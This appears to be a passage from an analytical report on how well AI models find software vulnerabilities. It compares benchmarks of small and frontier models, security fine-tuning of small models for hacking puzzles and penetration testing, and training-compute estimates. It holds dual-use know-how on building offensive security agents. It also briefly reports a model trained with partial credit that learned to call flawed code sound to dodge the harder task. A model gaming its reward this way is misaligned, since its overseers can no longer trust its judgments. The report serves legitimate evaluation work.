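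Semgrep concluded that none of the five models finds these flaws "without extremely revealing hints". This holds for the OpenBSD flaw but is too strong for the FreeBSD one, because all three proprietary models identified the overflow in every attempt when given the function.

Semgrep's test doesn't separate small models from large ones, because the frontier models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did no better than Qwen 3.6-plus when given whole files. It also doesn't compare Mythos Preview with its predecessors, because Semgrep didn't run Mythos Preview. Anthropic's scaffold let the model run the program and start again many times. An older model that found a flaw in 5% of whole-file attempts would fail all eight of Semgrep's attempts about two times in three, but it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts.

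*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) offers a better comparison of open and proprietary models. David and Gervais tested three models on six flaws that Anthropic had publicly linked to Mythos Preview or that they could match to Anthropic's claims with high confidence. They gave each model the right file, tools for reading the source and three attempts per task, but no hint about the flaw. GPT-5.5 found the flaw in 5 of 18 attempts. The open-weight Kimi K2 found it in none, although it submitted 21 candidate flaws, more than either of the other models. The third model found one flaw. David and Gervais call this model Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to the much older Opus 4. None of the three found the OpenBSD flaw.

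In AISLE's test, Kimi K2 had recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time and earned an A− on the OpenBSD one. It probably failed here because it had to choose among many suspicious places in a file of several thousand lines. GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all three attempts on FreeBSD. However, GPT-5.5's 18 attempts cost $61, while Kimi K2's cost $3.50, so the same money would have paid for about 300 more attempts by Kimi K2. GPT-5.5 is also a newer model, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone.

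### Letting the scaffold narrow the search

AISLE answers this objection by saying that a good scaffold narrows the search, so nobody has to hand the model the right function. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, from Vidoc Security, another firm that sells a security product, showed that this can work for frontier models. The model under test first divided a file into chunks, and a separate agent then examined each chunk and could read other files. Opus 4.6 found both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in all three runs. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD flaw.

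Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. The improvement is too large to be luck, though the agents' ability to look things up may have contributed along with the chunks. Both models gave only partial answers on a flaw in FFmpeg and another in the encryption library wolfSSL. Scanning one file cost less than $30, but scanning all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel could still cost up to $1 million. A cheap model would make such a scan affordable.

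A smaller model may also be able to follow a plan it could not write. SRLabs, a security consultancy, found that a Gemma 4 model lost track of its instructions when given one broad prompt, but produced usable findings when the same work was split into six narrow tasks. Claude could write such tasks from a list of file names, without seeing the code. A frontier model still does part of the work in this setup, but only once per project.

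In *System Over Model*, Fort tested cheap models directly by building nano-analyzer, a scanner of about 1,700 lines. It sends every file through the same steps without running the program. A cheap model first writes a short briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it. In a second request, the model uses this briefing to look for bugs. It then reviews each finding sceptically over several rounds, during which it can search the rest of the code. In a final request, it decides whether the finding stands.

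Six models each searched the full 1,653-line file for the FreeBSD flaw, three times with the flaw present and three times after it was repaired. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and falsely reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-120b was right all six times. The earlier count was 12 false alarms in 18, so the improvement is large, but the new count leaves out false alarms about other parts of the file. After Anthropic published the flaw, AISLE also tuned the prompts for memory errors in C, the class of bug this flaw belongs to. Fort reports no such result for the OpenBSD flaw.

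He then ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model. Hundreds of findings survived the review. Fort ranked them by confidence and checked the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost under $100 in model use. This is good evidence that a tiny model can find new bugs in heavily reviewed code. But Fort didn't check most of the findings, so nobody knows how many of the rest are real. He also doesn't name the coding assistants, and a frontier model may have done some of the final checking.

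An outside researcher, clearbluejar, repeated the experiment with open-weight models and published all the runs. *System Over Model, Tested* describes scans of the roughly 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw with Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20b. After review, 30 findings from Gemma's scan were still marked valid, but only one was a real defect, and it was not the FreeBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-20b's scan ended with 21 findings marked valid and the FreeBSD flaw marked uncertain.

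Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the file that contains it, so its first miss was bad luck. GPT-OSS-20b's review kept the finding in 11 of 14 repeats. The false alarms persisted across repeat runs, but fell when clearbluejar added a step that made the same model trace each finding back to a point where an attacker could reach it. This step cut Gemma's list from 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4, and it kept the famous flaw in all five tests. The remaining findings still needed checking by hand. clearbluejar teaches a paid course on building such systems, but anyone can check the published results.

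The code that clearbluejar scanned has about 20,000 lines. At Gemma's rate before the extra step, the whole kernel would yield about 11,000 findings, compared with the hundreds that Fort got with a different model. Network code probably gets more reports per line than the rest of a kernel, so the true figure may be lower, but the number of reports clearly depends heavily on the combination of model and scaffold.

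### Ninety-five flaws instead of one

Most of these tests rely on the same two flaws. AISLE's researchers later built a much larger test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), from 95 vulnerabilities that their own system had found in eight open-source projects. They gave ten models the files containing each flaw but no description of it, and scanned each case four times using a scaffold similar to nano-analyzer. Five of the models were open-weight, with 3 to 13 billion active parameters, and the other five were cheap proprietary models.

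| Model | Weights | Flaws found in four scans, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | proprietary | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | proprietary | 58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | proprietary | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | open | 52 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | open | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | proprietary | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | proprietary | 46 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | open | 40 |
| Mistral Small 4 | open | 38 |

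The results are much more favorable to cheap models than David and Gervais's. Four scans found 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one did, and mixing models helped more. Twelve scans split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four scans with GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 for $128.

Within a model family, the larger model found more flaws. GPT-OSS-120b found 12 more than GPT-OSS-20b, and GPT-5.4 mini found 12 more than GPT-5.4 nano. Across families, the model with more active parameters often found fewer. Differences in data and training methods probably explain much of that.

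Cheap models were much worse at finding flaws in C, the language of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C. Simecek and colleagues suspect that the evidence for a flaw in C is often spread across many functions, outside the files the model sees.

Two features of the test favour cheap models. It includes only flaws that AISLE's system had already found, and the models knew which files to read. The researchers note that the test cannot measure a false-positive rate because every case contains a flaw, but they do report about four findings for each flaw found. Each model averaged about 1.7 other findings per case, some of which may also be real flaws. If sets of files without flaws produced as many, a search of 10,000 sets would yield about 17,000 such findings.

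The test did not use a frontier model to detect bugs, so it cannot show how far behind the cheap models are. Four scans with GPT-5.6 Terra, which Simecek and colleagues treat as a frontier model and used to judge the answers, would have cost roughly $320, at two and a half times Luna's price per token. All 26 authors worked for AISLE or were affiliated with it, but they released the data and raw runs, so anyone can add the missing comparison.

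### AISLE's finds in real software

AISLE's strongest evidence is its list of flaws that maintainers have confirmed. According to Simecek and colleagues, by July 2026 the list held 287 publicly numbered vulnerabilities in 78 projects, 134 of them rated high or critical. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort credits AISLE with 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities that the encryption library OpenSSL disclosed in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic also reported one of these flaws, 63 days after AISLE did.

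These finds are real, and many predate Mythos Preview, which shows that it wasn't needed to discover serious flaws in well-guarded code. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort draws a stronger conclusion, that AISLE matches Mythos Preview at discovery. He points out that of the eight security advisories FreeBSD published in April 2026, three credit Anthropic and three credit AISLE. But such counts depend on how long each company searched, which neither has published. They also favour the company whose finds are further along in the disclosure process, and most of Anthropic's were still unpublished that April.

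Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project and is independent of both companies, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), that scans by AISLE and two other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably to a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Fort credits AISLE alone with over a dozen, though he also writes that at least five of the published ones are AISLE's. A later Mythos Preview scan reported five vulnerabilities in curl, and Stenberg's team accepted one, with low severity. Fixes prompted by the earlier tools had already removed the easier flaws, so curl was a hard test for any new tool. The result still suggests that those tools had left Mythos Preview little to find there.

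AISLE's record is better evidence about its system as a whole than about small models, because the company has not published how many of its finds came from small models. In April, Fort wrote that the company had used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and had its best results with models from other developers. He later described them as "widely available or open-source-derived", which could include anything from GPT-OSS-20b to GPT-5.4. Fort also concedes that the bare-bones nano-analyzer would probably miss most of the OpenSSL flaws that the production system found.

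### Which claims hold up

AISLE and Semgrep both say that a model's scaffold, the software around it, matters more than the model. Both companies sell scaffolds and gain if customers believe this, so their agreement deserves some suspicion, but Semgrep's figures support the claim. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), the number of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three scaffolds.

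That benchmark contains 144 confirmed examples, from four codebases, of a class of web flaw that lets one user open another user's records. The open-weight GLM 5.2 found about 23 of them and Mythos Preview found 20, with similar rates of false reports. A difference of three flaws is too small to support Semgrep's claim that an open model beat Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also ran inside an Anthropic product set to look for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method than it used for GLM 5.2.

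The other models are easier to compare with one another. Claude Opus 5 found about 55 flaws, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, found about 35. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap proprietary model, found about 50, more than Terra. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which came second in AISLE's benchmark, found only about 10 here. It had no list of files to examine this time, and it may also be poor at finding this kind of flaw.

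The evidence supports AISLE's claim that cheap models can recognise serious flaws, at least when the mistakes are fairly direct. It also supports AISLE's claim that a scaffold can find the right place in the code without human help, since nano-analyzer and Vidoc's agents both did so for the FreeBSD flaw. It does not support the claim that small models match Mythos Preview at discovery, because no small model in these tests recovered the full OpenBSD flaw without a hint, and AISLE has published no false-positive rate for a full scan.

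Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding bugs lies mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter, partly because a model that can build an exploit can check its own findings. Cloudflare ran other frontier models in the same scaffold as Mythos Preview, and they found "a fair number" of the same bugs. Cheaper models may well find many of them too, but someone would have to pay for checking the extra false alarms, and the $100 cost of AISLE's weekend effort doesn't include the hours people spent on it.

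## How far does security training take a small model?

Security training makes small open-weight models much better at the kind of task they train on. In the clearest experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters and security training solved slightly more hacking puzzles than a model with 32 billion parameters and no such training. But researchers have mostly compared such models with frontier models that were already out of date, using puzzles, practice machines or code with known flaws. Most of the small models also learned by copying larger ones, and none has a public record of finding zero-days comparable to Big Sleep's or Mythos Preview's.

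### Copying successful attempts

Most teams use imitation, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning. A stronger model, the teacher, attempts many security tasks while software records everything it reads and writes. An automatic check discards the attempts that failed. The small model then works through the remaining transcripts and practises predicting each word the teacher wrote. Training adjusts the small model's weights to reduce this sum:

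loss = −Σ log p(the teacher's next word)

Here p is the probability the small model gave to the word the teacher chose. A word adds 2.3 to the loss if p is 10% and 0.7 if p is 50%. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts only the teacher's own words and leaves out its tools' output, because the small model has to learn which command to type, not what the computer will print.

Good transcripts are scarce in security. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated them for capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a prepared program or decode a file to find a hidden string called the flag. The contest servers usually disappear afterwards, but players publish accounts of their solutions. The researchers collected 6,188 of these accounts and used two copies of DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model. The first copy was given only the puzzle and tried to solve it.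 The second used the published solution to simulate the computer's output, and could add a hint when the first got stuck. No real program ran. The researchers kept 9,464 transcripts in which the first copy reached the right flag.

The same researchers then built a version with real programs. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 old puzzles into working containers and had two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attack them. Hints from published solutions raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 30% to 34% and Qwen3-Coder's from 24% to 33%. The researchers deleted the hints from the transcripts before training. They also changed port numbers, file paths and other details between attempts. After four attempts per puzzle, DeepSeek-V3 had solved 217 puzzles with these changes and 156 without them. The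 final training set had only 486 transcripts, at most two for each of the 274 puzzles that the models solved. The other 384 puzzles contributed nothing, because a small model trained by imitation gets examples only of what its teacher managed to do.

Training on finished transcripts takes little compute. The small model trained for two passes over 486 transcripts of at most 32,768 tokens each, or fewer than 32 million tokens in total. Much larger models made thousands of attempts to produce those transcripts.

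### Learning from an automatic check

Reinforcement learning can work without a teacher if there is a way to check whether the model succeeded, for example by finding the flag or crashing the program.

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds and scores 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.125, so the success counts as +0.875 and each failure as −0.125, before a rescaling step. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups, so reinforcement learning works poorly on tasks far beyond the model's current ability.

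Partial credit reduces this problem. *Mastermind* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real flaws in 188 projects. This model proposes strategies, a second model with fixed weights carries them out, and the score depends on how many intermediate milestones each attempt reaches.

Partial credit has to be designed carefully. Nie and colleagues tried GRPO on code that their teacher models had misjudged. An answer earned the top score for spotting a flaw and naming its type, a middling score for only spotting it, and little for getting it wrong. After this training, the model was much more likely to call flawed code sound. They suspect that it had learned to avoid the harder job of naming the right type. They dropped GRPO and used imitation alone.

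Even with an automatic check, a small model can still depend on a large one. The score of Team Atlanta's retrieval model, for example, depended on patches that a larger model wrote.

### Four trained systems

Nie and colleagues trained VulnLLM-R to detect flaws in code, and Phung, Le and colleagues (2025) trained the model in *xOffense* for penetration testing. The table compares these two models with the puzzle solvers. The puzzle counts are calculated from published percentages.

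| System | Base model | Training data | Test | Before training | After training | Commercial model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero | Qwen3 32B | 9,464 simulated attempts | 323 hacking puzzles | 71 | 108 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 126 or 140 |
| CTF-Dojo | Qwen3 32B | 486 attempts on real programs | The same puzzles | 71 | 103 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 126 |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5 7B | Reasoning about roughly 13,000 code samples | Labelled code in Python, C and Java | Shown only on a chart | F1 of 0.72, 0.74 and 0.87 | o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet: both lower |
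| xOffense | Qwen3 32B | Solutions for over 1,000 practice machines, and other security texts | 33 penetration-testing tasks | 10 | 24 | GPT-4o: 7 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flaws a model catches with the share of its reports that are correct.

### Hacking puzzles

The puzzles come from three collections of increasing difficulty, and the gains were uneven.

| Model | High-school level (91) | University level (192) | Professional level (40) | Total (323) |
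|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 38 | 3 | 2 | 43 |
| Qwen3 8B, Cyber-Zero | 59 | 12 | 4 | 75 |
| Qwen3 32B, untrained | 60 | 9 | 2 | 71 |
| Qwen3 32B, CTF-Dojo | 76 | 20 | 7 | 103 |
| Qwen3 32B, Cyber-Zero | 75 | 26 | 7 | 108 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the teacher | 75 | 12 | 11 | 98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79 | 35 | 12 | 126 |

This is the best evidence that training matters, because the trained and untrained models used the same scaffold and had the same limit of 40 turns per puzzle. Training on simulated attempts improved results about as much as a fourfold increase in parameters. Even after training, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 33 more puzzles than the 8-billion one. CTF-Dojo's transcripts also helped the largest model most, adding 32 puzzles to its score and 18 to the smallest model's.

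Training on CTF-Dojo's 486 transcripts worked almost as well as training on Cyber-Zero's 9,464, which suggests that an attempt on a real program is more useful for training than a simulated one. Scores rose almost steadily as the researchers added transcripts, so a larger set might raise them further.

Both trained 32-billion-parameter models solved more puzzles than DeepSeek-V3, although they had learned from it. This is possible because they were trained only on its successful attempts, many of which had relied on hints from human experts. On the 40 professional puzzles, however, DeepSeek-V3 solved 11 and each trained model solved 7. With so few puzzles the gap could be luck, but it fits the warning by Zhuo and colleagues that simulated transcripts may not capture the reasoning that complex challenges need.

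The comparison with commercial models is less reliable. The same researchers report 39.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one paper and 43.3% in the other, or about 126 and 140 puzzles. That difference is larger than the ten-puzzle gap between the Cyber-Zero model and its teacher. Both papers appeared in August 2025, three months after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models, but their main comparisons stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 40-turn limit may also have narrowed the gap with commercial models, since AISI found that newer models gain more from larger budgets.

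The researchers took reasonable care to keep the test puzzles out of their training data. Cyber-Zero left out solutions from every competition in the tests, and CTF-Dojo removed three overlapping puzzles. But the test competitions took place between 2017 and 2024, so the base models may have been trained on published solutions before any security training. That could inflate all the models' scores, including Claude's, but it can't explain why the same base model improved after security training.

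General training in agent work did not produce these gains. Cyber-Zero also tested models that another group had trained to repair software. The 7-billion-parameter version solved no puzzles, while an ordinary model of that size solved 11%. This repair model had largely stopped following instructions, which the paper attributes to overly narrow training. The 32-billion version solved 13%, compared with 23% for an ordinary model of its size. After further training on security transcripts, the two repair models solved 17% and 26%.

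### Finding flaws in code

Of the small models, VulnLLM-R has the strongest claim to beating frontier models. Nie and colleagues had two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, judge each code sample eight times, and kept for training the shortest chain of reasoning that led to the right answer. Where every attempt failed, the two models tried again with short rules about that type of flaw, which recovered about 30% more data. The researchers wrote 73 of these rules by hand. Finally, they trained VulnLLM-R on summaries of the reasoning, which made it faster and slightly more accurate.

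A version trained to give only the answer, without reasoning, shows what the copied reasoning added. The table gives F1 scores.

| Version | Python, all flaws | Python, unfamiliar types | C, all flaws | C, unfamiliar types | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Answer only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The answer-only model did better than the model trained to copy a larger model's reasoning on the full Python and C tests, where most flaw types had appeared in training, but much worse on new types. It had probably learned to recognise surface patterns. Copying the reasoning seems to have taught the other model something closer to a general skill, which matters more in real software.

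The Java result is weaker evidence than it looks for Nie and colleagues' claim that the skill carries over to a language the model had not trained on. Every Java sample came from Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs, and the training data included Juliet's C and C++ programs. The researchers removed samples that shared 20 consecutive tokens with the training set, which catches copied text but not the same mistake written in another language.

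A 32-billion-parameter model trained in the same way scored 0.68 on C and C++, compared with 0.60 for the 7-billion-parameter model in that experiment, but the two were almost equal on Java. The 0.60 does not match the 0.74 for C in the main results, so comparisons between the paper's tables need caution. Qwen3, a newer 8-billion-parameter model, beat the 32-billion-parameter model on Python and came close on C, so a newer base can make up for a smaller size, as with commercial models.

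Between 40% and 53% of the function-level test samples were flawed, whereas most real code is not. Nie and colleagues therefore also tested the model on five projects from DARPA's contest, with about 25 known flaws among 8,826 functions. Their scaffold gives the model each function and some of the code that calls it, and lets the model look up other functions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of the 3,347 functions examined in FreeRDP, which contained two of the known flaws, and o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. VulnLLM-R raised the fewest false alarms, but it found fewer of the flaws in Nginx. Its low false-alarm count is useful for a cheap first pass over a large codebase. It doesn't show that the small model is better at finding bugs, because a model was credited with finding a flaw if it flagged any function that the official patch changed, without having to explain or trigger the flaw. Claude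 flagged more than half the functions, so it would have hit many of the flaws by chance.

The commercial models also worked in a scaffold designed for VulnLLM-R, which had trained on transcripts from that scaffold. They were out of date as well. When Nie and colleagues published in December 2025, GPT-5 had been available for four months. XBOW had found it far better than o3 at attacking websites, so o3 was a poor stand-in for the frontier.

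The fuzzers in the comparison also had a weak setup. Each ran on one processor core for 24 hours per harness, a quarter of the processor time that Zhang and colleagues gave theirs.

### Penetration testing

xOffense is the only one of the four that attempts a whole attack on a running machine, from finding open services to gaining control. Phung and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 32B with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which amount to less than 1% as many parameters. They describe the hardware as a machine with an Nvidia A100 processor, so the training itself was probably cheap. The training data consisted largely of solutions from three websites that host practice machines, together with machine-written reasoning steps.

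The jump from 10 solved tasks to 24 is the largest gain here, but part of it may come from the scaffold. xOffense gives the model specialised agents, a plan that it revises after failures and a searchable library of attack techniques. The results table labels the untrained Qwen3 "base", the same label it gives Llama models running without VulnBot, an earlier scaffold. If the label means the same thing for both, the untrained model had no scaffold, and the gain reflects both training and the scaffold. Phung and colleagues credit the searchable library for some of the difference. Incalmo's success with Haiku 3.5 shows that a scaffold can greatly improve results without further training.

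The comparison with larger models has further problems. The figures for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 match those that VulnBot's developers had already published, so they probably come from that earlier work rather than a new test. Phung and colleagues also report that their model completed 79% of the smaller steps within the tasks and Llama 69%, but these percentages do not measure the same thing, because the counts behind them imply 317 steps for one model and 210 for the other. A version of the paper from April 2026 still compares xOffense with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024.

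The tasks were also familiar. Eleven of the 33 use well-known real flaws, such as Heartbleed and Log4Shell, and most of the rest are textbook exercises in weak passwords, faulty permissions or insecure websites. A second benchmark uses practice machines from VulnHub, one of the sites that supplied the training data. Phung and colleagues say they kept the test machines out of training, but practice machines tend to repeat the same weaknesses, so a model can prepare for one by studying others. Such preparation probably helps against poorly maintained real machines, but success on these benchmarks is little evidence that the model could get into a well-defended network.

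### What the larger models contributed

VulnLLM-R and both puzzle solvers depend on larger models for their training data. Nie and colleagues used open-weight teachers for the reasoning data, but they used OpenAI's o3 to produce transcripts of an agent looking up code because o3 was better at using tools. Some of their small model's skill therefore comes from a frontier model that its developers could not have built.

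Zhuo and colleagues avoided models from OpenAI and Anthropic, citing restrictions on training with those models' outputs. They achieved most of the improvement with the open-weight DeepSeek-V3. That makes the method available to any team with modest hardware, but the small model's abilities still depend on the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and on the people who wrote the puzzle solutions that the hints came from.

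More recent work has used more data. *Feyospace-v1* (Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training three open-weight models on 164,269 checked attempts, with average gains of about 24% on CyberGym and 10% on hacking puzzles. It lists access to strong teachers as one of the main constraints.

### Zero-days in real software

Cyber-Zero, CTF-Dojo and xOffense were built for puzzles and practice machines, and their published tests cover only those. VulnLLM-R comes closest to a record of finding flaws in real software. Nie and colleagues ran its agent on the latest versions of five popular projects and report 15 zero-days. They name neither the projects nor the flaws, so, unlike with the best-known finds of Big Sleep and Mythos Preview, outsiders cannot check how serious the flaws are or whether maintainers accepted them.

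A small specialised model may have found many vulnerabilities without this being public. AISLE, for example, doesn't say whether it trained any of the models behind its finds. The best public evidence that security training helps in major software comes from Google, whose specially trained version of Gemini 3.5 Flash found 17% more confirmed issues in Chrome's JavaScript engine than the ordinary version. Google has not published the size of either version. The small models gained much more than 17% on puzzles.

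## How much compute did these models take to train and run?

Training took between about 2 × 10²³ and 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the open models whose developers have published enough to estimate it. Several models that security researchers call small took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's estimates for closed models go up to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Running the models takes far less compute. An open model could have handled every model call in DARPA's final on about 15 data-centre chips. On cyber tasks, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months.

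### Counting tokens and counting chips

The rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per training token is easy to apply to Llama-3.2-3B, the base of Team Atlanta's retrieval model. Meta's model card gives 3.2 billion parameters, all of them active, and up to 9 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI has not said how many tokens it used to train GPT-OSS-120b, so for that model we have to count chips instead:

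training compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed achieved, is usually 30 to 50%. OpenAI's model card reports 2.1 million hours on the H100, an Nvidia chip with a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the usual 16-bit number format. At 30% utilisation:

(2.1 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 50%, the result is 3.7 × 10²⁴. The smaller GPT-OSS-20b took almost ten times fewer hours, so its total is roughly 2 to 4 × 10²³.

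Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because counting chips usually means guessing their utilisation. The two methods can be compared for two of the models. DeepSeek built R1 by training its V3 model further, and reported 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.8 million chip-hours for V3. The token count gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the chip-hours give 3 to 5 × 10²⁴, so the methods agree.

The two estimates agree less well for Llama-3.2-3B. Meta's 460,000 H100-hours imply 5 to 8 × 10²³ FLOP, three to five times the estimate from token count. The chips may have run at only about 11% of their peak speed, or some of the hours may have gone to work other than the final training run.

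The same doubt applies to GPT-OSS-120b. Its chip-hours would correspond to between 70 and 120 trillion tokens, two to three times what Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models. OpenAI may have used that much text, or it may have included the hours of reinforcement learning, when chips spend much of their time generating attempts and work less efficiently. Even with only the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3, GPT-OSS-120b would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

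### The models side by side

The table uses token counts where the developer published them and chip-hours for the two GPT-OSS models. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 3.2 billion | 9 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
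| GPT-OSS-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | not published | 2–4 × 10²³ |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 7.6 billion | 18 trillion | 8 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | not published | 2–4 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
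| Qwen3 32B | 33 billion | 33 billion | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | not published | not published | not published | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | not published | not published | not published | 5 × 10²⁶ |

GPT-OSS-120b, the model that did best in AISLE's tests of single functions, has only 5.1 billion active parameters but took more than ten times as much compute to train as Llama-3.2-3B. Even Qwen3 8B, the smaller base model in the hacking-puzzle experiments, probably took more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3 32B has fewer active parameters than DeepSeek R1 but took twice the compute, because Alibaba trained it on more than twice as much text. At 40% utilisation, training Qwen3 32B would have occupied a thousand H100s for about seven months.

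For some models, the compute figure in their own row omits most of the compute used to produce them. Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by cutting down an 8-billion-parameter model and training the result on the outputs of that model and a 70-billion-parameter one. Training the two larger models, each on about 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, about 40 times the figure in Llama-3.2-3B's row.

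Later training adds little compute by comparison. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 chip-hours for turning V3 into R1, about 5% of what V3 had taken. Security training can take even less. Training Qwen3 32B on CTF-Dojo's transcripts took at most about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 could do in six hours at 30% utilisation. Training the base model had taken about a million times more compute.

### What we know about the closed models

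Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute relies on second-hand reports of how long the training ran and on what hardware. Epoch AI therefore labels it speculative, which allows for an error of up to 31 times in either direction. With an error that large, GPT-4 could have needed less compute than Qwen2.5 7B or more than Grok 4. However, the label is based on the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be more accurate than that. For models whose developers report the inputs directly, Epoch AI allows for an error of three times.

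Nobody appears to have published a compute estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 or the GPT-6 models that followed. Epoch AI sometimes estimates other models' compute from their benchmark scores, by fitting a curve to models with known compute and reading off the compute that would produce a given score. The same could be done for these models, but we couldn't use the results to test whether compute explains cyber skill, because the method assumes that compute explains the score. Epoch AI excludes such estimates from studies of that kind.

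If Epoch AI's figures are about right, Grok 4 took 70 times as much compute to train as Qwen3 32B, while GPT-4 took only three times as much as Qwen3 32B. An open model that fits on a single server can therefore be close in training compute to the leading closed model of two years earlier.

### Running DARPA's final on an open model

The seven finalists in DARPA's contest spent about $82,000 on model calls. To convert this into chip time, we need to estimate how many tokens they used. Trail of Bits and Team Atlanta together used about 17.5 billion tokens for $50,500, or $2.90 per million. If the other five teams paid the same average price, all seven used about 28 billion tokens, which we round to 30 billion.

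The next assumption is the model. DeepSeek R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so at two operations per parameter per token the total is:

2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

An H100 at 30% utilisation performs about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the whole contest would take about 87 chip-days. Finishing that work within the six days of the final would require about 15 chips, or two servers with eight chips each. R1's weights take up about 670 gigabytes in an 8-bit format, slightly too much for one such server, so even a single team would need two. GPT-OSS-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, would need only about 12 chip-days for the whole contest.

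DeepSeek's records support the estimate for R1. In early 2025 the company said it was processing about 776 billion tokens a day on an average of 227 eight-chip servers. At that rate, 30 billion tokens would take 70 chip-days. DeepSeek could reuse stored results for more than half of the text its models read, and agents that reread their own conversations can do the same.

The token count is the least certain input to this estimate. The teams' combined $82,000 would buy about 51 billion tokens at Trail of Bits' price of $1.60 per million, or about 13 billion at Team Atlanta's $6.20. AISI more recently paid about $85 for a run of 100 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at that price $82,000 would buy 96 billion. These token counts imply between 40 and 280 chip-days for R1. Chips on a small private cluster also sit idle more often than DeepSeek's, which could easily double or triple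 the time.

Even 280 chip-days on R1 would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/460 of the compute used to train it. This estimate doesn't show that R1 would have found the same flaws.

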